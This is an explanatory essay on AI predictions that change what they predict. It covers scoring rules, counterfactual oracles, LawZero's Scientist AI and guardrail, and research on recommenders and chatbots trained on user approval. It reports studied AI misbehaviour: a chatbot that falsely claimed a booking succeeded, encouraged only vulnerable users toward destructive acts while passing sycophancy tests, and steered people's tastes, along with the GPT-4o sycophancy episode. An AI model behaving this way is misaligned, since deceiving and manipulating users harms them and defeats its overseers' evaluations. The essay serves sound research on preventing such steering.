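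By the same equation, the error can be large only if the audience responds strongly to the forecast. Since p is never more than ½ away from ½, the error under the Brier score is at most half the largest slope of f. If raising a forecast by ten points would raise the true chance by only a fifth of a point, the slope is 0.02 and the error is at most one percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound is about 0.22 times the slope, less than half the Brier bound.

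For questions with two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can reduce the error further. If we know a limit on the slope, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to construct a rule that makes the error as small as we like. They also prove that any such rule must penalize a mistake near one probability far more than the same mistake near another, and that this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An AI trained this way might learn to be precise about probabilities near two thirds but imprecise about those near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

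Such a rule would not settle the founder's case either. When several answers are self-consistent, a strictly proper rule always gives the highest expected score to the largest or smallest one, so 0.8 is never the best. The exponential rules in their proof favour whichever answer gives a higher probability to the outcome listed first, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would change which future the expert preferred to announce.

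Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors might be, using the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. In one, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes. Across the 948 runs that finished in time, the best-scoring report was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent answer. Wrongly moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.10. Half of the reports were within 0.08 of the true probabilities, and a quarter were off by more than 0.14.

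These averages depend on the random functions. Each column of the matrix defining the audience's reaction was drawn independently, which gives announcements a lot of influence, probably more than most forecasts have. The simulations also assume an expert who steers, using knowledge of f to pick the report that leads to the best score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods that hold the event's probability fixed while adjusting the report can instead lead to self-consistent answers. Which answer they reach depends partly on the starting point.

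### A test of false predictions

Reaction functions are easy to write down but hard to observe. When a forecast of success comes true, the outcome alone does not show whether the forecaster saw real promise or the forecast caused the success. The cleanest way to separate the two is to issue predictions that contain no information.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* uses a 1968 study by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson as its main example of a prediction that changes what it predicts. They gave all the children at an elementary school a nonverbal intelligence test and told the teachers that it could predict intellectual "blooming". They then picked about 20 per cent of the children at random and told the teachers that these children would make remarkable gains over the next eight months. When the children retook the test eight months later, the chosen group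 had gained significantly more than the rest.

Because the children were chosen at random, they were no more promising than the others on average, so the difference in gains must have come from the prediction or from luck. The proposed explanation is that when teachers expected more of a child, they changed their manner towards that child, the work they set and the feedback they gave.

The experiment is good evidence that a baseless prediction can help make itself true, but weak evidence about how often or how strongly AI predictions do so. It covered one school, and a statistically significant difference may be small. It compared children the researchers had singled out with children they had not, which gives two points on a reaction function and little information about its slope elsewhere. An average gain for the group also doesn't mean that the forecast came true for each child. Finally,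 the teachers had reason to trust the researchers and their test. People might believe an AI more or less than that, and the effect would change accordingly.

### Errors that leave no trace

Outside an experiment, people usually don't notice that a prediction has changed the outcome. Suppose a thousand founders all have the reaction function in Heitzig's example. If an oracle tells each of them 0.1, about 100 succeed, and an auditor who compares the forecasts with the results finds the oracle perfectly calibrated. If it tells each of them 0.9, about 900 succeed, and the auditor finds the same. In neither case could the auditor tell from the records that the other forecast would have changed the number of successes by about 800.

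The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz includes self-fulfilling predictions among the problems with AI in her book *Prophecy* (2026), according to a review by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas. An essay in The Economist (2026) compares such predictions to perfect crimes because they produce no error signals. In its hiring example, if an AI judges someone unemployable and most companies use similar systems, that person will not get a job, and nobody will learn whether she would have been an excellent employee. Companies do find out when someone they hired turns out badly, so they can correct only that kind of mistake.

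In medicine, a patient's recorded outcome may appear to confirm a prediction that helped cause it. *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (Mayli M., 2021) describes Chris, a patient in a coma whose brain tests predict a poor outcome. His doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment because of the prediction, and he dies. The prediction came true, and it would have come true even if he could have recovered with further treatment. If a hospital later trained a model on his case, the model would learn that patients with his test results die.

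A prediction can also change how an event is measured without changing the event itself. When software forecasts a lot of crime in a district, a police department may send more patrols there. The officers then record offences they would otherwise have missed, so the recorded crime rate rises toward the forecast even if people in the district behave as before.

A self-defeating prediction looks wrong when people act on it and prevent the outcome. If a school system warns that a pupil is likely to drop out, but her teachers step in and she graduates, the records will show the warning as a false alarm. Engineers who judge predictors only by their accuracy will therefore tend to correct useful warnings like this one and keep harmful self-fulfilling predictions, because those look accurate.

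It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for the outcome. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that the people who made the prediction can reply that they were only describing what was likely, while the people who acted on it can reply that they were only preparing for what was predicted. Both groups treat the outcome as if it would have happened anyway. The first reply is more convincing when the prediction comes from an AI without goals, because its makers can truthfully add that it wasn't aiming for any outcome.

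Analysts can recover some of the missing information by recording every prediction alongside its outcome and treating the prediction as a possible cause of that outcome, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe. This works if the predictor includes some randomness, because similar people then receive different predictions. It can also work without randomness, for example if the predictor gives only a few distinct answers, because two nearly identical people can then fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. It may fail if the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of what the system knows about each person, because similar people then always get similar predictions. Randomising is the surest remedy, but it means telling some founders 0.1 and others 0.9 even when their companies are alike.

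## Designs that stop a predictor from choosing its effects

A capable predictor whose answers change events could choose each answer by comparing the futures that different answers would cause. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing how they score the predictor, what it learns from, or what form its answers take. At most, these designs stop the predictor from steering, and its answers still change events.

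### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. If release brings the highest reward, the oracle will give that answer. Its designers could remove this incentive by switching it off before anyone reads its answer, but an oracle whose answers are never checked has no incentive to be right.

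Their solution is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Users ask about some quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle computes an answer, and a random device then decides what happens to it:

- Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer.
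- Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system waits for the outcome, measures F and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, S is the scoring rule, and I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. If people do read the answer, the reward is 0, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. This holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic system.

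*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the world without readers, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world with them. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so users would not lose any real answers.

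Erasures can be expensive. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work and the answer is erased, someone must still test the treatment, or the oracle will have no incentive to answer such questions well. The hospital also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's prediction might then reflect what happens after people read the second one's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured how much accuracy the design gives up. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. These profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the predictions. When investors and consumers saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the prediction. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

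Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction. If the oracle announces 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The announcement raises the company's profit by 1.8, though nothing in the oracle's training rewarded it for doing so. The self-consistent answer would have been 10.5. Under the same formula, even a perfectly trained oracle has a mean squared error of about 19 on published answers across all 26 companies, so a typical miss is a little over 4.

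Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read the answer knows that the assumption "nobody reads this" is false.

For warnings, though, a world where nobody reads the prediction may be the right one to ask about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. Suppose an oracle predicts how many people a flood will kill if nobody acts, and engineers respond by raising the levee. If the oracle had accounted for its warning's effect, it might have predicted hardly any deaths, giving the engineers less reason to act. The objection also doesn't matter where the reaction function is flat, as it is for whether a drug works. It is much stronger for the founder, who wants to know her chances after her investors have read the answer.

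### Two predictors and one prize

Another way to deal with a reader's reaction is to ask for a separate prediction for each possible reaction. Suppose the hospital buyer is choosing between drug A and drug B, and asks how likely each is to meet the hospital's target if she orders it. Once she has ordered a drug, the prediction can no longer affect whether it meets the target. But the predictions can still affect which drug she orders, and that creates a new problem.

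*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this problem with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, whose numbers can be applied to the buyer's case. Drug A has a 50 per cent chance of meeting the target and drug B has a 25 per cent chance. The buyer orders whichever drug has the higher prediction and scores the predictor with the logarithmic rule. If the predictor is honest, she orders A, and its expected score is log 0.5 = −0.69. If it instead claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance but reports B honestly, she orders B, and its expected score is 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.56. The predictor scores better when she orders the worse drug, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's.

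Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single predictor and a buyer who always takes the option that looks best. Hudson's solution adds a second predictor and gives each one its own score minus the other's. For each drug, the buyer uses the more favourable of the two predictions. With more than two predictors, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores.

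| What the predictors report | Drug ordered | First predictor's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | A | 0 |
| The first claims 20% for A, the second is honest | A | −0.22 |
| Both claim 20% for A | B | 0 |
| The first claims 90% for B, the second is honest | B | −1.19 |

If both predictors understate drug A, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the honest figure, so the arrangement isn't stable. Ordering a more predictable drug no longer helps either predictor, because it raises both scores and the subtraction cancels the gain.

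Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the buyer picks the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and all predictors report honestly on that action. Only a zero-sum score can achieve this. Predictors have less incentive to be honest about the drug she doesn't order, because nobody scores their predictions about it. Under a stricter rule, the buyer picks an action the predictors disagree about whenever there is one, which gives them a reason to be honest about every action.

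These proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and the stricter rule depends especially heavily on this assumption. In a toy environment, Hudson found that training on the zero-sum score removed manipulative behaviour a model had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive to manipulate did.

The buyer's order still depends entirely on what the predictors report. If both learned from journals that left out the failed trials, they may overrate a drug equally and get the same zero payoffs as if they had been right. The design also needs a decision-maker with a list of actions. But the founder's chances depend on what many investors and employees do after reading the answer, and nobody could ask for a separate prediction for every combination of their choices.

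### A predictor that never learns from its effects

Counterfactual oracles and joint scoring remove the reward for steering from a predictor that would steer if rewarded for it. LawZero instead wants to train a predictor, called Scientist AI, that never acquires a preference about what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this design.

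The Scientist AI's training data separate factual observations from communication acts. Factual observations include direct measurements, the results of running code, and proven statements. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, with who said it, where and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The system would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis to weigh against the rest of the evidence. LawZero calls this sorting contextualisation. An ordinary language model learns to continue a swindler's letter in the swindler's style, whereas the Scientist AI should learn only that a swindler wrote it. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the sorting but no finished algorithm.

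The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. If someone enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and all the data. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate hypotheses, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each hypothesis is and can average over several sets of them to improve its answer.

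Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal may depend on what a prediction leads to. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the risk of a predictor making its own predictions come true with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. To prevent this, engineers compute the Predictor's loss from a fixed dataset and use the same data to choose which saved version to keep. They may record the effects of its answers, but only as ordinary observations in the dataset for a later training run.

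Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats predictors the same way before and after any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the starting assumptions unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Announcing a higher chance of a step to the right makes that step more likely. Swapping left and right gives an equally plausible future, so an invariant predictor has to behave symmetrically. It cannot push the point towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would push towards −5. It could still push the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, a question they leave open.

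The Predictor can account for its own influence, unlike a counterfactual oracle. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training it on questions about how likely an event would be if the Predictor output q, for different values of q. This is LawZero's answer to the objection that ignoring one's own effect reduces accuracy. In the founder's case, the Predictor would estimate the whole reaction function but get no reward for moving her towards one end of it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting these estimates right is an open problem.

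Surrounding software, called the Scaffold, then looks for a self-consistent answer to release. If there are several, it chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues permit a lower predicted probability of harm as one criterion. If there are none, the Scaffold can choose an answer that is nearly self-consistent. A Scaffold that picks the least harmful answer is steering. LawZero accepts this but wants any such choice to be made by code that people can read, outside the neural network.

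### The guardrail

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, it checks whether the release would be dangerous. Designers specify a harmful event H. The Predictor estimates the chance of H if the answer goes out and the chance of H if no answer does. In simplified notation, the check is

Δ = max(0, L(H if the system releases q) − L(H if it gives no prediction)),

where L is the log-odds, L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold returns "noprediction".

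In LawZero's example, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause a harm on the designers' list, so the Scaffold withholds the figure. LawZero does not give the chance of that harm if the user gets no answer. If that chance were 1 per cent, Δ would be about 3.7.

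Because the threshold is in log-odds, it limits how much an answer can multiply the odds of harm. With α = 0.1, an answer may raise the odds by about a tenth. If the chance of H is one in a million, the answer can add about one in ten million. If the chance is already 10 per cent, it can add nearly one percentage point.

The guardrail changes which answers people see, and the ones that pass still influence them. The design also relies on withholding an answer being safe. A doctor who gets no answer about a drug interaction still has to treat the patient, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. The same Predictor also supplies both the answer and the estimate of its danger, so one gap in the data can distort both. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

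### What the safety theorem claims

Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would together raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They measure the increase with the ideal Bayesian posterior because nobody has access to the true probabilities.

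They group possible Predictors by training loss, so that each group contains Predictors about equally far from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. The theorem states that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

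In each group, the dangerous share is at most C times its starting value, and the starting value is at most R, so the average over all groups cannot exceed C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Nobody can directly compute either number, so the safety case depends on the arguments that both are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 users who began healthy. Suppose this harm requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical turns for each user, and that 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

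That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But the errors of neural networks are often related. A Predictor that underestimates the danger of flattery in one conversation will probably underestimate it in thousands of others, so a single mistaken generalisation could have the same effect as many separate errors. The real R could then be far larger than the illustration suggests. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity they rely on can break down if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

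The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but failing to find any would not show that R is small.

The full safety case rests on these assumptions:

- Training raises the dangerous share within a group by at most a factor of C, and never reaches kinds of Predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. The proof itself needs only this.
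- R is small for the harm in question.
- Training is consequence-invariant.
- Nobody has chosen the starting assumptions or the data to produce a particular effect.
- Even an ideal Predictor's answers, after passing the guardrail, stay within the limit over the whole deployment.

Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and deployments in which several Predictors interact. The theorem's standard is the answer that the available data support, so the theorem does not cover the case of the missing drug trials. It addresses hidden, coordinated deception and does not protect against an honest answer that misleads thousands of buyers in the same direction.

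### Answering with a range

Heitzig wants to remove the choice that LawZero leaves to the Scaffold. When several answers are self-consistent, a rule fully determines the set of probabilities that his oracle reports. Readers might act on only part of that set, so he requires the answer to remain correct however they narrow it down.

The construction starts from nothing and builds upwards:

1. Estimate the chance of the event if the oracle declines to answer. This baseline is the first member of the set.
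2. For every part of the current set, estimate the chance of the event if readers took that part as the answer. Add the results to the set.
3. Repeat until the set stops growing. If the answer has to be an interval, fill in the gaps each time.

A larger set always has at least as many parts to react to, so the operation in step 2 never gives a smaller result for a larger set. By a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, there must then be a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged, and the oracle reports that set. (In some cases the repetition only approaches it.)

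The earlier reaction function, f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p, has 0.6 as its only self-consistent answer. Suppose that the chance is 0.5 if the oracle reports nothing, and that readers who are given a range act on its midpoint. The set starts at 0.5 and grows to the interval from 0.5 to 0.56, because f(0.5) = 0.56. Applying f again moves the upper end to 0.584, then to 0.594 and on towards 0.6, so the oracle reports "between 50 and 60 per cent".

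If readers act on the midpoint of the reported range, 55 per cent, the true chance becomes 58 per cent, which lies inside the range. A counterfactual oracle would have announced 50 per cent, and the true chance would have become 56. The range is slightly too wide, because the true chance is at least 56 per cent whichever part of it readers act on. It includes the values below 56 only because the chance would have been 50 per cent with no announcement. Reporting the range also still affects the event, raising its chance from 50 per cent to 58.

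For a steadily rising reaction function like this one, Heitzig proves that the interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer reached by applying f repeatedly, starting from the baseline. He assumes that f is continuous and that readers who hear a range react no more extremely than they would to some single value within it. If f is flat, the interval shrinks to a single number.

Every rule of this kind faces the objection that a tie-break can take no account of consequences and still affect what happens. In his treatment of the startup example, Heitzig assumes that the founder has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle stays silent, and that a wide range unsettles her and pulls her chances towards that figure. The smallest suitable set then runs from 0.10 to 0.40, with gaps. He also offers a more even-handed rule, which requires the set to include every self-consistent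 single answer and gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. Under his assumptions, the founder's chance of success is about 22 per cent after she hears the narrower answer and about 41 per cent after she hears the wider one. Among a thousand such founders, about 190 more would succeed with the wider answer.

Heitzig can reply that the oracle did not make this choice, because designers fixed the rule before anyone asked a question. This answers the worry that a capable system will learn to pick the futures it favours, but it doesn't make the rule's effects neutral. Designers who adopted the wider answer because it helps founders would be steering through the oracle. Heitzig leaves open which of the two rules is better.

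### Ten billion safe answers

Each of these designs deals with one answer at a time, or with a handful of them together. A popular system gives billions. Suppose a guardrail withholds any medical answer that adds more than one in a million to its reader's risk of serious harm. Every answer the system gives adds one in a billion, a thousandth of the threshold, so all of them pass. After ten billion answers, the expected number of people harmed is

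10,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 10.

A guardrail might block any answer whose estimated risk of harm exceeds one in a million. If ten billion answers pass, each with a one-in-a-billion risk of harming one person, the expected number of people harmed is ten. If the harms are independent, the chance that nobody is harmed is about 1 in 22,000, even if the Predictor is honest and all its risk estimates are correct. If each answer carried a risk close to the threshold, about 10,000 people would suffer harm. To keep the expected number below one, designers would have to set the threshold at one in ten billion, and they could hardly check such small estimates against experience.

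LawZero's threshold is in log-odds, but small increases can add up there too. Suppose H is a single catastrophe with a chance of one in a million if the system never answers. Each answer raises the log-odds by 0.001, well under a threshold of 0.01. If the increases are additive, ten thousand answers raise the log-odds by 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the chance of catastrophe to roughly 2 per cent.

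Armstrong and O'Rourke described a version of this problem. They also proposed an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers, but warned that two such oracles might give answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Bengio and colleagues write that many releases that are each acceptable could combine into a larger effect. Their definition of a dangerous Predictor therefore covers the whole deployment, and they list the guardrail's adequacy over that deployment as a separate assumption. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget and dividing it among its answers, either in fixed shares or by keeping a running total. They leave the details to future work, along with the question of how risks combine when several Predictors are in use.

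A budget would also require designers to decide how much total expected harm to accept, which the guardrail lets them avoid. With a limit of one expected harm, the medical system above would have to stop after its first billion answers, even if they had saved thousands of lives, because the guardrail counts harms but not benefits. It also misses any harm that designers haven't written into H. A toxin or a death is easy to specify as an event, but a slight shift in what millions of people believe is not, so answers that cause one will pass unless somebody has worked out how to define it.

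## How training can bring steering back

LawZero's guardrail checks the answers of a finished predictor. Companies rarely leave a deployed system alone, though. They collect data on what users do with its outputs, train a new version on that data and release it. A system that starts with no stake in its effects can acquire one in three steps:

1. An output changes some of the people who read it.
2. Those people click, rate or buy differently, and the company records what they do.
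3. Training makes the outputs that preceded good results more likely.

The first two steps involve influence but no steering. They also happen when a bank refits its credit model to last year's borrowers. Steering returns at the third step if training rewards an output for what people did after the output changed them. Suppose the hospital buyer gives a thumbs-up to any answer that makes her feel confident. Training on her ratings will then favour those answers, whether or not the drug works.

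### A test with two random numbers

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that a learning system's behaviour causes in its own data. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

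In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A is exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for B adds 0.25 to the error on B but removes the error on A, so the total falls to about 1.25.

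Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. It corrects each prediction using the error at the same step, and by then the previous prediction has already determined whether A varies. The learner never gets credit for making A easier to predict, so it doesn't learn to.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. If a learner happens to predict more than 0.5 for B, its A becomes easier to predict, so it scores well and the procedure copies it. Large populations often failed the test, even though each learner still used gradient descent with the same measure of error.

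Steering can also come back without selection among learners. In a companion test, an agent repeatedly chooses between defecting, which always gives a higher immediate reward, and cooperating, which raises its reward on the next turn. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent with Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward from each action, and set it to count only the immediate reward, which should have led it to defect. In three of the five runs they show, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate on turns when its earlier cooperation had already raised the reward, and this inflated its estimate of the reward from cooperating. Setting a system to count only immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if it ignores the future.

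As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another. This worked in both tests but not in their toy news recommender, where population-based training reached high accuracy sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among learners with the same accuracy, the extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the opportunity. The researchers built the recommender so that showing an article always raised interest in its topic, so the experiment doesn't show how much real news feeds change their readers.

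### Recommenders that move people's tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when engineers reward a recommender for engagement over a long series of choices. The paper simulates users whose tastes are points on a circle. They all start near 130 degrees, and their tastes drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to serve well. Users choose less randomly in some regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there.

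The long-term recommender moved nearly everyone's tastes to one region. A short-term recommender, rewarded only for the next choice, pulled tastes in the same direction but much less strongly. Carroll and colleagues then retrained both with a penalty for moving tastes away from two baselines, the users' starting tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

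| Recommender | Tastes at the time of choosing | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on engagement, but what users ended up choosing had almost no value when judged by their original tastes.

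The penalty largely fixed this, but by Carroll and colleagues' own figures, the long-term recommender lost about 30 per cent of its engagement. They call this loss slight, though few companies would agree. The penalized recommender also still steers, because its training rewards it for keeping tastes near a baseline that its designers chose. Krueger and colleagues had warned about the difference between removing a reward for changing people's preferences and adding one for preserving them. They often prefer removing the reward, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

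Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and they note that not all real settings are like this. Their results show that long-term rewards can produce steering, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

### Chatbots trained for approval

Language models can respond to the same incentive in many more ways, because a chatbot can change its wording for each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to give more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

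Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs again. They liked replies that supported the idea, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

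Williams and colleagues then changed the setup so that only 2 per cent of the therapy users responded well to such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from background information about their character. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language were about the same as before the training.

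The remedies they tried worked only in part. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather.

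The training and the chatbot together were steering, according to Kenton and colleagues' causal test. It is less certain what the chatbot itself was doing. When Williams and colleagues let it write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they acknowledge that some were implausible. They argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce the effect. This argument depends on companies training on users' ratings, which OpenAI did the following year.

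### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because it had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

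Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It believes the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's account of the update is the best public evidence that training on approval has changed a widely used system in the way the simulations predicted. But it is one company's early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI described a general shift towards pleasing people, which is simpler than the behaviour of Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which picked out vulnerable users.

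### What sycophantic answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports how common sycophancy is and how it affects users. The researchers gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models told the writer they were not in 51 per cent of cases.

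They then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person at fault, and saw an AI's reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. In both, chance decided whether the AI was sycophantic. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, and these were the differences between the sycophantic and the non-sycophantic AI:

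| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 points (62%) | +1.03 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 points (9%) | +0.46 points (9%) |

The column for people's own conflicts better reflects ordinary use, and the effects there are modest but clear. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. One possible reason they were less willing to apologize is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

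Both experiments compared one AI with another. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic AI sided with the human majority, disagreeing with the person at fault. Part of the difference may therefore come from good advice making people more willing to apologize, rather than from flattery making them less willing. Also, people said what they would do immediately after they finished reading or talking, so the experiments don't show how often people later apologized or whether anyone came to depend on the AI.

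In the version published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total. They again found that a single interaction made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. Across the 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

The simulations had to assume that people give higher ratings to answers that leave them more sure of themselves, and these experiments show that real people do. A company that trains on such ratings will tend to get a more sycophantic chatbot. The ratings reward pleasant answers, but they don't reward making users less likely to apologize. A chatbot trained this way steers towards approval, and the damage to users' relationships is a side effect that the company did not intend.

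### Keeping the versions people return to

A company could stop training on ratings and still favour influential systems when it chooses which version to keep. Suppose it builds 20 equally accurate versions, with no training signal that rewards flattery or return visits. The versions differ slightly, by chance, in how much they flatter, and the company keeps the one that brings back the most users. If flattery alone determined who came back, the winner would on average be 1.87 standard deviations more flattering than a typical version. If the correlation between flattery and return visits were only 0.2, the expected gain would be 0.2 × 1.87, or about 0.37 standard deviations. Five rounds at that correlation would add nearly two standard deviations, provided each new set of 20 varied around the previous winner as much as the first set varied.

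The speed depends on how many versions compete. With two versions per round instead of 20, the expected gain falls to about 0.11 standard deviations.

Krueger and colleagues showed the mechanism working in simulated populations of learners, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they would rather return to the sycophantic AI. Such preferences can decide a launch, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response.

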